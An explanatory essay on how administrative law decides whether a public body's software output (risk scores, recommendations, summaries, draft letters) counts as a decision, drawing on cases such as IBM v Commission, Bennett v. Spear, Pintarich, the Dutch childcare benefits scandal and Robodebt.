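# When it is unclear whether a public body's AI system decides or only informs

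## What counts as an administrative decision

Public bodies use software to help work out who receives a benefit, who owes tax and which companies to inspect. Some of these systems apply rules that programmers wrote by hand. Others use machine learning, where a program derives its own rules from past cases, and the newest use language models, which produce text. *Evolving AI-based Automation*, by Galetta and Hofmann, shows that the amount of work these systems take over varies widely. In Norway, software decides most individual tax cases and more than 70% of applications to the State Educational Loan Fund. Italy's energy regulator, ARERA, relies on AI tools to choose which companies to scrutinise, but its officials make the final decision about them.

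With many AI systems, it is hard to tell whether the system decides or only informs. For example, a benefits office may buy a program that scores applications for fraud risk, describe the score as information for its caseworkers, and then find that they refuse nearly every application with a high score. The distinction matters because under administrative law, the law on how public authorities use their powers, most of what a citizen can demand of an authority depends on whether it has made a decision.

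An administrative decision is an act by which a public body uses a legal power to settle a matter for a person, such as refusing a housing benefit or granting a building permit. It has a legal effect, which means it changes someone's rights, duties or legal status. A building permit, for example, gives the builder the right to build. A preparatory act, such as an opinion or a report, is a step towards a decision, and a person normally cannot challenge it on its own. A doctor's report may ensure that a disability claim fails, but the claimant's legal position does not change until an official refuses the claim.

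### What hangs on the difference

An official who decides a case must give the person concerned the factual and legal reasons for the result. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini compares legal systems in Europe and beyond and finds this duty in all of them, alongside transparency, participation and review by a court. Some countries have added duties for automation. In France, a public body that bases an individual decision on automated processing must tell the person concerned and, on request, explain the system's rules. But an agency that regards an output as only background to a decision may see no duty to mention it.

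The right to be heard applies earlier in the procedure. People can answer a case against them only if they learn of it before the authority has made up its mind, so the authority has to disclose something about the case by then.

Time limits for an appeal run from the decision, so a person who mistakes the decision for an interim step may miss the deadline. Suing over an interim step is also a mistake, because the action is premature and the applicant may not be able to correct it. In Automec, a competition case available on the legal database BAILII, the EU judges held that an applicant who had challenged a preparatory act could not amend the action to cover the act that followed. Access to a court therefore depends on challenging the right act at the right time, which is hard even when every step comes in a signed letter.

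### The EU rule: binding legal effects

The leading European case is *Judgment of the Court, IBM/Commission, Case 60/81* (1981). In December 1980, after an investigation of several years, the European Commission's Director-General for Competition wrote to IBM that the Commission had opened formal proceedings over the company's marketing practices. He enclosed a statement of objections, the document in which the Commission sets out its case and invites a reply. IBM asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul both the opening of proceedings and the statement, but the Court dismissed the action without considering its merits.

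Under the rule the judges applied, a person can challenge a measure only if it has binding legal effects on their interests that distinctly change their legal position. The measure's form does not matter in principle, so a plain letter can be a decision if it has those effects. When a procedure has several stages, a court will normally review only the measure at the end that definitively sets the authority's position. It can review an earlier measure only if that measure has binding legal effects of its own and concludes a special procedure distinct from the main one.

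These steps had real consequences for IBM. The Commission could not fine it without first taking them, and the company now had to mount a defence. The judges regarded both as ordinary effects of any procedural step. They accepted that a statement of objections may show a company that it runs a real risk of a fine, but called this "merely a consequence of fact, and not a legal consequence". They contrasted the statement of objections with the letter in which the Commission gives a company its preliminary view of an agreement the company has notified. That letter changes the company's legal position by removing its existing protection against fines.

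The Court made IBM wait for the final decision because earlier review would have drawn the judges into questions on which the Commission had not yet taken a position. In the Court's view, IBM lost no protection by waiting, since it could raise any defect in the preparatory steps when it challenged the final decision. The Commission had also argued that if companies could challenge every step, they would have to contest each adverse one or accept that it bound them. The Court did not decide whether it could intervene early against a measure that lacked even the appearance of legality.

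The judgment applies to acts of EU institutions, and national courts apply their own rules. However, the Commission told the Court that the national systems it knew drew the same distinction. According to a headnote on the research service Lexploria, later EU case law also holds that mere recommendations, opinions and, in principle, internal instructions cannot be challenged.

Under this rule, a risk score that exposes a claimant to an investigation looks very much like a consequence of fact, which counts against treating the score as a decision. But a court that looks to substance has no reason to accept an agency's claim that a software output is only advice. Later review also depends on the person being able to identify the defect by then. IBM had the statement of objections, but a claimant who receives a refusal letter may never learn that a score existed.

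### The US test: final agency action

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act gives people a right to challenge "final agency action". The test for finality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bennett et al. v. Spear et al* (1997), and Hickman (2023) describes it as the framework for present-day analysis. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency, ran an irrigation project in Oregon and California that might harm two endangered species of fish. By law it had to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, which issued a "biological opinion" that the project was likely to jeopardise the fish and that the Bureau could avoid this by keeping two reservoirs above a minimum level. The Bureau said it would comply. Ranchers and irrigation districts, who stood to lose water, sued the Service.

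The Court set two conditions. The action must mark the "consummation" of the agency's decision-making, which rules out tentative and interim steps. It must also determine rights or obligations, or have legal consequences.

In *Bennett v. Spear*, nobody disputed that the Fish and Wildlife Service's biological opinion was final. The government argued that it was not binding, because the Bureau of Reclamation could still decide how to run the reservoirs. Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, gave that freedom little weight. An agency that departs from a biological opinion must put its reasons on record, and anyone who knowingly harms a protected species risks heavy fines and up to a year in prison. If the agency follows the conditions attached to the opinion, the same harm is lawful. The opinion therefore had legal consequences because it worked as a permit.

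Scalia also wrote of the "virtually determinative effect" of these opinions, and the government conceded that agencies very rarely went against them. But the judgment does not hold that advice becomes a decision once everybody follows it. Those remarks come from the part on standing, where the issue was whether the ranchers could trace their loss to the Service. On finality, the Court relied on the change in the legal rules that applied to the Bureau, and it criticised the government for confusing the two issues. It also distinguished two earlier cases, about a census report to the President and a list of military bases for closure that he could accept or reject as he pleased. The report and the list were not final because they did not affect anyone's legal rights.

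The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes Co., Inc., et al* (2016) shows how fine the line between advice and decision can be. The Army Corps of Engineers tells landowners whether their property contains federally protected waters. A "preliminary" determination advises that there may be such waters, while an "approved" one states definitively whether there are. An approved determination binds the Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency for five years, so an unfavourable one denies the owner the protection from government enforcement that a favourable one would give. The Court therefore allowed three peat-mining companies to challenge theirs immediately, even though the Corps might still revise it on new information, taking what it called a "pragmatic" approach to finality.

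Critics doubt that the *Bennett* test leaves much room for pragmatism. Earlier decisions looked for a direct and immediate effect on a party's day-to-day business, an approach that a Legal Sidebar from the Congressional Research Service says *Bennett* effectively replaced. Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, objects that the second condition overlaps with the test that separates binding rules from non-binding guidance, and so seems to keep courts from reviewing guidance until an agency enforces it. A score that shapes thousands of cases but formally binds nobody would probably escape review in the same way, since each person could challenge the final refusal but could hardly challenge the score itself.

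### Why both tests assume people

Neither court had to consider an earlier step taken by a machine. Both relied on the unstated assumption that a person would think about the matter between the preparatory act and the decision. The Commission could call its objections provisional because its officials had to reconsider the case once IBM replied, and could withdraw any objection they no longer believed. The list of military bases was advice because a President would consider it and could reject it. Under both tests, a court classifies an act by its position in the procedure and its formal force, so it does not have to check whether the person making the decision used the freedom the law gave them.

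People also defer to other people, as the government's concession in *Bennett* shows, so the problem did not begin with software. Software does increase the number of cases, and it can leave the next person with less information to assess. A system may produce only a numerical score, without the kind of record on species and habitat that lets a reader dispute a biological opinion.

Galetta and Hofmann describe the result as a *trompe-l'oeil*, a painting that tricks the eye into seeing depth. The final act, which people can challenge in court, looks the same as before, but the way it is produced has changed, with consequences for reason-giving, participation and accountability. They add that in most cases the software already contains interpretations of the law and elements of discretion. If they are right, part of the decision is made before any case arrives, in an office that no claimant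 deals with. Ferrari Zumbini responds to the same difficulty by proposing to classify decisions as human, automated or hybrid. That is a sensible description, but with a hybrid decision one still has to find out whether the human or the automated part settled the case.

### What a system hands over

An output is whatever the system produces. Outputs differ in how much work they leave to an official.

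| Output | Example | What the official still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Satellite images show that a field lies fallow | Apply the rule to the fact |
| Score | 82 out of 100 for risk of fraud | Work out what the number means in this case |
| Category | "High risk" | Decide what follows from the label |
| Recommendation | "Refuse" | Agree or disagree |
| Draft | A refusal letter, with reasons | Edit, sign or discard it |
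| Executed result | A speeding fine that a camera system posts to the driver | Nothing, unless the driver objects |

An output near the top of the table can have more legal force than one near the bottom. If a statute grants a subsidy only for cultivated land, a finding that a field lies fallow settles the claim, although it is only a finding of fact. Galetta and Hofmann similarly argue that in routine cases where the law leaves an authority no real discretion, data from an AI system may oblige it to adopt a binding decision. By contrast, an official who receives a complete draft letter may read the file and write a different one.

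Two benefits offices with identical software could treat the same score of 82 differently. In the first, the caseworker reads the file, talks to the applicant and considers the score alongside everything else. She can approve the claim without explaining herself to anyone. In the second, managers have told staff to refuse any claim that scores above 80 unless a supervisor agrees to approve it, and the caseworker cannot see what produced the number. Both agencies may describe the score as an aid to their staff. That would make it an advisory output in both offices, meaning one that the agency describes as information for an official who decides. In the second office it is also a determinative output, meaning one that settles the case in practice, whatever the agency calls it.

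*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which identical algorithms produced different organisational outcomes in different settings. It also criticises schemes that classify systems purely by whether the AI suggests, offloads or supersedes a human judgement. A system that "suggests" might produce one number or several paragraphs, and an official can examine the paragraphs in ways they cannot examine the number. So neither the technique nor the type of output is enough to determine the legal status. That also depends on what the office did with the output, which is where arguments start over Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and over whether a human's involvement was meaningful.

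### Who answers, to whom and for what

Accountability means that someone must explain and justify conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Any one of these elements can be missing even when the others are present.

Accountability requires someone to answer, and for software Rystrøm and colleagues name the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system and the vendor that built it as candidates. There also has to be a body to answer to, such as a court, an ombudsman, a parliament or a superior. The conduct at issue may be one refusal, the threshold of 80 or the choice to buy the system, and a body with power over one of these may have none over the others. For example, a court that hears an appeal against a refusal can annul it but leave the threshold in place for the next applicant. There must also be possible consequences, such as annulment, compensation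 or discipline, because an explanation alone does not hold anyone to account.

*Bennett* shows how easily a public body can dispute the first part. The ranchers sued the Service, which had written the opinion. The government replied that any harm came from the Bureau, which made the final decision and which nobody had sued. If the Court had agreed, the Service would not have had to answer for advice that shaped the outcome, and the Bureau could have said that it had followed the experts. An agency with a scoring system can use both arguments itself. It can say that the caseworker made the decision if someone challenges the score, or that the caseworker relied on the score if someone challenges the decision.

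An agency may have a score from an AI system and a signed refusal, but no reliable account of how the score led to the refusal. It is then unclear whether the system decided the case or only informed the person who signed, and what test and evidence should settle the question. It also has to be settled who owes the claimant reasons and who is responsible for mistakes while this is unclear. Legislators and agencies face the problem too, and could try to specify the system's role before it is used.

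## How an advisory output comes to settle a case

A change in office procedure usually makes an advisory output decisive, as with the two benefits offices that treated a score of 82 differently. Nobody has to announce the change, so the agency's manuals may still describe the output as information long after it has begun to settle cases.

In *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), Australia's Attorney-General's Department gives an example of an automated step that only contributes to a decision. A computer extracts relevant data, without analysing it, for an official to review. The step only contributes as long as the official actually reviews the data and could reach a different result. This safeguard can fail in at least five ways.

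### Selection: a flag stops the payment

Agencies cannot check every claim closely, so they have always selected some for closer checks. A flag that only sends a file to an official does very little harm to an honest claimant. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, however, being selected was itself harmful.

In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities, who ran the benefit, adopted a "risk classification model" that scored each application and renewal for the risk that it was inaccurate. The model used machine learning and adjusted itself over time. Citizenship was one of its inputs, and applicants who were not Dutch citizens received higher scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authorities suspended the benefits of parents whom the model selected and put them under investigation.

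Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes how, when the model flagged someone as a fraud risk, a civil servant had to review the case by hand but received no information about why the score was high. The reviewer could look for mistakes in the file but could not assess the grounds for suspicion. If a signature was missing, the reviewer could not tell whether that or the applicant's nationality had raised the score. Clearing a file is also much harder when nobody can say what the suspected problem is.

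Parents faced the same difficulty. The authorities asked them for more evidence of their entitlement but consistently refused to say which information they considered false or which document was missing.

The score's status changed when the payment stopped. Until then, it was an estimate that a form might contain a mistake. After the suspension, the family had lost money and had to prove its case, although nobody had yet established a mistake. In IBM's case, the EU judges treated exposure to a possible fine as a mere consequence of fact. The loss of a family's childcare money would be hard to describe that way, so the suspension looks like a decision in its own right, and the score largely determined whose payments were suspended.

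Two features of the scheme made it less likely that a reviewer would correct the model. The tax authorities had to show that they seized enough money to cover the cost of fraud detection, which Amnesty International calls a perverse incentive. A reviewer who cleared many files would have been working against that target. The model also learned from experience, and Amnesty describes a loop in which it flagged people without Dutch nationality as potential fraudsters more and more often. An office that mainly investigates the people its model selects will find mistakes mainly among those people, and if those results go back into the model, they can raise the scores of similar applicants.

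Amnesty is a campaigning organisation, but it worked largely from official material, including a report by the Dutch Data Protection Authority and parliamentary documents. It blames the model for only part of the scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and which brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021. Rigid readings of the law and harsh rules, under which a missing signature could lead to a demand for a large repayment, caused much of the harm. The model helped determine which families faced those rules.

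### Unequal effort: rejecting takes more work than accepting

The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest what immigration enforcement staff should do next. The tool applies human-written rules, and the Home Office says it was not trained on past cases. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that it uses most of the data that immigration enforcement collects, including detention, health and vulnerability records and location data from electronic tags. Each rule includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions and recommends an action to consider. Officials see the results in order of priority and accept or reject each one.

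Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained training materials for the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. According to these materials, officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International believes this design pushes officials towards accepting recommendations, especially when they have a backlog.

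Suppose an official receives 80 recommendations a day and must spend three minutes explaining each rejection. Rejecting a quarter of them would take an hour of writing, while accepting all 80 would take none. A busy official might therefore accept more recommendations even without trusting the tool. This problem differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

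Agencies have good reason to ask officials to explain rejections, since the people who maintain the rules need to know where the rules go wrong. But an agency could also ask for reasons when officials accept a recommendation, or at least for a random sample of acceptances. It would then also learn about bad acceptances, which are the ones that could harm somebody.

The Home Office disputes that IPIC decides anything. According to a *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, the Home Office said it encourages staff to reject recommendations they think are wrong and sets no targets for how many they accept. It also said that clicking "accept" has no effect until a member of staff enters the action in the main casework system. This is its strongest point, because the extra step gives somebody a second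 chance to stop a mistake. How much this helps depends on whether that person reconsiders the case or just copies the recommendation across. If they only copy it, the recommendation has already settled what will happen by the time an official accepts it.

The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office says that it identifies which case a caseworker should take forward and never recommends whether to grant an application or release someone on bail. Privacy International found references in the training materials to recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit stay there. The ICO read the withheld material and accepted the Home Office's account. However, the regulator was deciding only whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, so its notice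 is not a ruling on whether officials exercise real judgement when they use the tool.

Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, lists IPIC among the tools that the British immigration system is trialling or using. The disclosed documents are good evidence that accepting its recommendations is easier than rejecting them, but much weaker evidence that officials accept recommendations they would otherwise have rejected. Figures on how often staff reject recommendations would help to show whether they do.

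### Silence: a query becomes a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme needed no machine learning. It relied on comparing two sets of records and dividing one number by another. Sheehy and Ng call it an AI system in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, but their broad definition of AI includes programs that apply fixed rules, and they put the matching of welfare data in that group.

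People on income-tested benefits had to report their earnings to the welfare agency, Centrelink, every fortnight. The tax office had a figure for each person's annual earnings. From 2016, software compared the two and picked out people whose tax records showed more income than they had reported. Centrelink then wrote to ask them to confirm or correct the information. If someone did not reply, or could not produce payslips that might be several years old, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and worked out what the person should have received.

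The following figures are invented and the benefit rules simplified, but the averaging works in the same way. Suppose that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, which is 13 fortnights, and claims nothing. Then she loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she has no earnings, truthfully reports that, and receives the full benefit:

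- Benefit received: 13 × $500 = $6,500
- Annual earnings: 13 × $2,000 = $26,000
- Average earnings: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Benefit due on that average: $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 a fortnight
- Benefit due for 13 fortnights: 13 × $50 = $650
- Apparent debt: $6,500 − $650 = $5,850

She owes nothing. The calculation has moved half of her wages into months when she had no job.

Suppose a man earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed the benefit for the same 13 fortnights and reported no earnings. His tax record also shows $26,000, but he does owe $5,850. The agency cannot distinguish between these two people using the annual figure alone, though the figure gives it a good reason to ask both of them what they earned and when.

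Centrelink treated the mismatch as a question until the time for a reply ran out, and then as proof, without any official having to look at the case. This also moved the burden of proof from Centrelink to the person, who now had to show that they had not been overpaid. Someone who had moved house and never saw the letter could therefore end up with a debt.

Sheehy and Ng report that the scheme produced wrong or inflated debts for more than 450,000 people. Recipients did not know that a computer had calculated the overpayments. They assumed that people had calculated and checked them, and that the amounts were therefore right. The agency treated a lack of response as a lack of objection, but many people had no objection because they thought the agency had already checked. Their silence was therefore even weaker evidence that the debts were right.

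Sheehy and Ng describe people who, as a result, lost their housing, could not afford food or killed themselves. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, later called for a consistent legal framework for automation in government, which Australia is still working out. According to the Attorney-General's Department, most automated decision-making in the Australian government uses fairly simple rules, so looking for this problem only in advanced systems would be a mistake.

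### Replacement: the official reads a summary

A summary can affect a decision even though it contains no score or recommendation. If an official reads it in place of the file, whatever the program left out has no influence on the decision.

For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in the use or governance of AI in British public services, between June and August 2025. One participant described a social worker who had used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment of someone's needs. The summary "called out something completely different" from the assessment. The participant said that if the social worker had not noticed, the person might not have received the right care plan.

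This single second-hand account cannot show how often such mistakes happen or how many of them people catch, but it does show how such a mistake can reach a decision. The system gave the official a shorter text that read like a finished account of the assessment. She could recognise the error only by comparing the summary with the assessment or with what she already knew about the person. A colleague who took over the case the next day and saw only the summary would have had nothing to compare it with, and might have got the care plan wrong despite having complete freedom in writing it.

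Other participants in the study wanted to keep AI out of decisions, such as those on benefit claims. A rule like that might not have covered the social worker, because she had asked only for a summary. Lyu and colleagues also heard that council staff secretly use ChatGPT and paste internal case notes into it. If an official does this, the file may not show that a program wrote the text the decision is based on.

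The Home Office has tested summaries more systematically. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots in two offices during 2024. On average, officials with the tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript than a comparison group. Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups, and none of the officials interviewed for the evaluation felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions.

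These results are encouraging, but the comparison of decision quality covers only summaries that had passed a check. Technical specialists in the pilots read every summary before an official could see it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of what happens when a bad summary reaches an official, which is the case that matters most here. The interviews add little on this point, because only 11 people took part and people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

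The designers also left out references to where in the transcript each point came from, to keep the pilot technically simple. An official who doubted a sentence in the summary therefore had to search the transcript for its source. Some officials said that this reduced the time they saved. It also made checking the summary more work than trusting it, much as rejecting an IPIC recommendation is more work than accepting it because the official has to write an explanation.

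The tool went into regular use in April 2026. That month, the minister responsible told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim and cannot use the tool to decide one. The Open Rights Group, a campaign group, objects in its June 2026 briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers do not have to check the summaries against the original material, and that applicants cannot see or correct them. Both accounts may be accurate, since an official can read a long transcript without comparing it line by line with the summary. The official may also read the transcript differently after seeing what the summary presents as the main points.

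The summary's influence depends heavily on when the official reads it. Some officials in the pilots used it to refresh their memory of a case, and someone who has already read the transcript can notice a mistake. If the official reads the summary first and then only skims the transcript, the summary has begun to replace the file. Its status has changed, although the official's screen and the Home Office's rules are the same in both situations. According to the Open Rights Group, the tool runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but officials who rarely find a mistake will have less reason to open the transcript.

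### Reuse: another agency treats the output as a fact

When agencies share data, an output can lose its qualifications. Suppose a benefits office gives a man a fraud-risk score of 82 and includes him in a list of high-risk claimants that it sends to the city's housing department. The housing database has no field for a score, so it records "fraud indicator: yes". A year later, a housing officer sees the "yes" and applies a rule that puts people with a fraud record at the back of the queue. She cannot see the score or the threshold for high risk, and she does not know that the benefits office investigated him and found nothing wrong.

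Here the output's status changes when the data moves from one system to the other. The benefits office can truthfully say that it never made a decision against the man, and the housing officer can say that she relied on an official record. He may need to persuade the benefits office to correct an entry in the housing office's database.

A recent case at the UK border shows how hard such a correction can be, although it concerned watchlist records and there is no indication that AI produced them. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced Helios, a border system that draws on data owned by other bodies. Under the previous system, a dedicated team had corrected errors in real time. With Helios, only the owner of the original data could amend a record, not the staff who used it. The Home Office had not set up a dedicated way to report errors to the owners, according to the ICO's *Home Office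 reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026). It had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to tell whose record was wrong.

During the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which no longer had the power to make the changes. A temporary reporting system became available more than a year later, in October 2025. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. The ICO linked the inaccurate information to people being wrongly detained for extra checks, and it reprimanded the Home Office in November 2026.

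An officer at the border could therefore doubt a record, or even know it was wrong, without being able to correct it. The same would apply to a risk score from another agency, which would also be harder to disprove than a wrong name or date of birth. But the border case is only an analogy, and the evidence for this route is thinner than for the other four. It does not show that AI outputs already circulate between agencies in this way on a large scale.

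### One thousand claims in three offices

An invented example shows how much the procedure matters when the software stays the same. Three benefits offices each receive 1,000 claims, and an identical program flags the same 150 as high risk. All three offices describe the flag as information for their caseworkers. Officials in every office read the other 850 claims, so only the flagged ones need counting. In all three offices, officials refuse one in five of the flagged claims they read properly.

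Office A has caseworkers read all 150 flagged files. They refuse 30 and approve 120. An official considers each case before it is refused.

Office B suspends all 150 claims and asks for more documents. Within the time limit, 110 people send them, and caseworkers read those files and refuse 22. The other 40 people do not reply, so the system closes their claims automatically, and they lose their benefit without an official having considered their case. The 88 people whose claims the office eventually approves also go without money while they wait, because of the flag alone.

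In Office C, the program drafts a refusal for each flagged claim and sends it after five working days unless a caseworker edits it. The caseworkers have time to read only 60 of the files. They let 12 refusals stand and change 48 to approvals, and the program sends the other 90 refusals unread.

| Office | Flagged claims an official read | Refused after reading | Refused unread | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
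| A: reads every file | 150 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| B: suspends until documents arrive | 110 | 22 | 40 | 62 |
| C: sends the draft unless someone edits it | 60 | 12 | 90 | 102 |

Office C refuses more than three times as many people as Office A, with the same program and the same claimants. If the 90 unread claims resembled the ones that caseworkers read, 72 of the people who made them should have received the benefit. In Office B the figure is 32 out of 40, but it is less certain because some people may have stayed silent when they realised that they did not qualify.

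Office C might not look like the worst of the three from the outside. It could report that its staff had overturned 48 of 150 drafts, or 32%, which sounds like strong human control, and each of its refusal letters could carry a caseworker's name. Finding the 90 unread refusals would require a record of which files the caseworkers had opened before the letters went out, and an office that regards the flag as mere information may not have thought to keep one.

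Sheehy and Ng propose a rule that would address this. Software could approve a claim by itself, but a human official would have to review every negative result. Applied strictly, the rule would reduce the last two offices' unread refusals from 40 and 90 to zero. It would also take up the staff time they were trying to save, which would tempt them to comply only on paper. Office C, for example, could have one caseworker click through 90 drafts in an afternoon.

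## Legal tests that look for an official's act of deciding

Office C sent out 90 refusals that no caseworker had read, and each letter could carry a caseworker's name. To classify such a letter, a court can look for a person who made up their mind about the claim. Judges in Australia, Canada and Italy have used or adapted this approach. An Australian court held that nobody had made a decision in the case before it. Canadian judges treat the official in charge of the case as the one who decided, whatever software they used. Italy's highest administrative court treats the software's rule as part of the administrative act.

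### Australia: nobody decided

The Australian test comes from the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich had not filed his tax returns on time for four years. In November 2014, the tax office billed him for about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. The law allows the tax commissioner to cancel this interest, and Pintarich's accountant asked for all of it to be cancelled. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer who could cancel interest in the name of a Deputy Commissioner.

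The two men spoke by phone in early December but understood their agreement differently. Celantano noted that the office wanted the tax paid in full "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich recalled hearing that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". He asked for the terms in writing to take to his bank.

Celantano typed some details into an ordinary office program that filled in template letters and used no AI. It produced a letter with the Deputy Commissioner's name at the end, and the office sent it before Celantano had read it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest up to that date. The sum was about $318,000 less than the amount on the statement of account. Celantano later testified that he had not expected the sentence about interest and could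 not explain how it got there.

Relying on the letter, Pintarich's bank lent him money, and he paid the whole sum on the due date. In February, Celantano told the accountant that the office was still considering the interest. The office refused most of the request in May 2015, which left $344,604.90 to pay, and later told Pintarich that it had issued the letter in error. A year after the refusal, it cancelled part of the interest, partly because the letter had led him to borrow. Pintarich challenged this last decision in court. He argued that the office had already used its power in December 2014 by cancelling nearly all the interest, and could not use it again.

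Two of the three appeal judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, rejected Pintarich's argument. They agreed with him that the letter, on its natural reading, meant the payment would settle both the tax and the interest. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses the conclusion. The letter was an outward act, but the mental process was missing because Celantano had not yet considered whether to cancel the interest. He did not think he was allowed to, since an internal policy limited officers at his level to $75,000. He was wrong about his legal authority, but his mistake helped to show that he had not made up his mind.

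The majority took this test from a case about a refugee tribunal member who had signed his decision just before a late submission arrived. Nobody doubted that he had reached a conclusion, and the issue was whether he could still change it. The majority acknowledged this difference but saw no reason not to apply the test to tax interest, though they accepted that it might not suit every context. In another case, two organisations had applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. A court held that the council had refused one application by approving the other, even if nobody had separately considered the refusal.

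Moshinsky and Derrington conceded that their ruling might seem unfair and might make it harder to rely on official letters. They thought such cases would be rare, and added that a court would usually need evidence before accepting that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion. In *Pintarich*, the evidence was Celantano's testimony, his notes and his later conduct. An agency will hold most evidence of this kind, so the requirement protects the recipient only if the agency's own records and staff contradict its case.

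The judges had asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the tax office was subject to estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on an assurance that another person has relied on. He tried to add both arguments, but the court refused because the tax office might have called different evidence if he had raised them at trial. The case therefore leaves open whether someone in his position could hold an agency to its letter on other grounds.

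### The dissent and the response

Justice Kerr would have allowed the appeal. He looked at the events from the outside and considered whether Celantano's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had authority over the interest, was handling Pintarich's request and meant to send him a letter. Kerr compared him with an official who dictates a letter, gets back a version with a mistake and signs it without checking. That official has made a decision, though not the one they intended. But under Kerr's approach, a dog catcher who sends out a tax demand has not made a decision, because he has no power over tax.

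Kerr also objected that the tax office accepted the letter's payment arrangement as its decision but denied having decided anything about the interest. Kerr saw "a high degree of artificiality" in this. The majority answered that Celantano had thought about the payment arrangement but not about the interest, so each needed its own conclusion. This is consistent with their test, but Pintarich and his bank had no way to tell which sentences an official had thought about.

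Kerr, concerned about automation more widely, wrote that the expectation of a human mental process may be becoming "an artefact of the past", since Australian agencies already used automated systems for bulk decisions. Some statutes solve the problem with a deeming provision, which treats a computer's decision as that of a named office-holder, but the tax office did not rely on one in this case.

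Kerr's approach would not necessarily have bound the tax office permanently. Australian law sometimes allows an authority to treat a decision with a serious legal flaw as void and decide again. The Deputy Commissioner chose not to argue this, so Kerr did not rule on it. This option would let agencies correct bad letters without denying that they had made a decision. The dispute would then be about a legal flaw, which both sides can examine, rather than what an official was thinking.

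In October 2018, the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear Pintarich's further appeal because it had too little prospect of success. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called this a missed opportunity. She argues that the legal idea of a decision should change to reflect how agencies now work. She also doubts that such cases will be rare, citing a journalist's list of 29 legislative provisions, from 11 federal agencies, that let computers make decisions. The list shows how far automation had spread, but it is weaker evidence that many people are in Pintarich's position, because under those provisions a computer's output counts as a decision without any mental process. The risk falls on people who receive letters that no such provision covers.

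Huggins also reports that when the tax commissioners appeared before a Senate committee, Senator Eric Abetz asked how taxpayers could now rely on letters from the office. Neil Olesen, the Second Commissioner, agreed that the mistake looked bad and said the office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable. Those steps may well prevent some errors, but they give no rights to a person who receives another mistaken letter.

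### Canada: the official decided

Canada's immigration department uses a program called Chinook to handle large numbers of visa applications. Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian applicant, applied for a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators. An officer at the embassy in Ankara refused it, noting, among other things, that the business plan projected profits of over $540,000 in the first year without evidence of any clients. In *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), he argued before the Federal Court of Canada that artificial intelligence had made the decision, and that the decision could not be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input.

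Justice Brown dismissed the case. He found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision, although he accepted that it "had input assembled by artificial intelligence". He held that the use of AI was irrelevant, because a court reviews whether the procedure was fair and the decision is reasonable in light of the record. To hold otherwise, he wrote, would "elevate process over substance". He did not examine how strongly the software had influenced the officer, the kind of issue that EU judges considered in *SCHUFA*, a case about credit scores.

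Prehar's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* points out that nobody had briefed the court on how the Chinook software works and that the government had not rebutted the applicant's description of it. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the department maintains that Chinook does not use AI for decision-making and neither makes nor recommends decisions. The main Canadian precedent on AI in visa decisions may therefore concern a program that did not contain AI.

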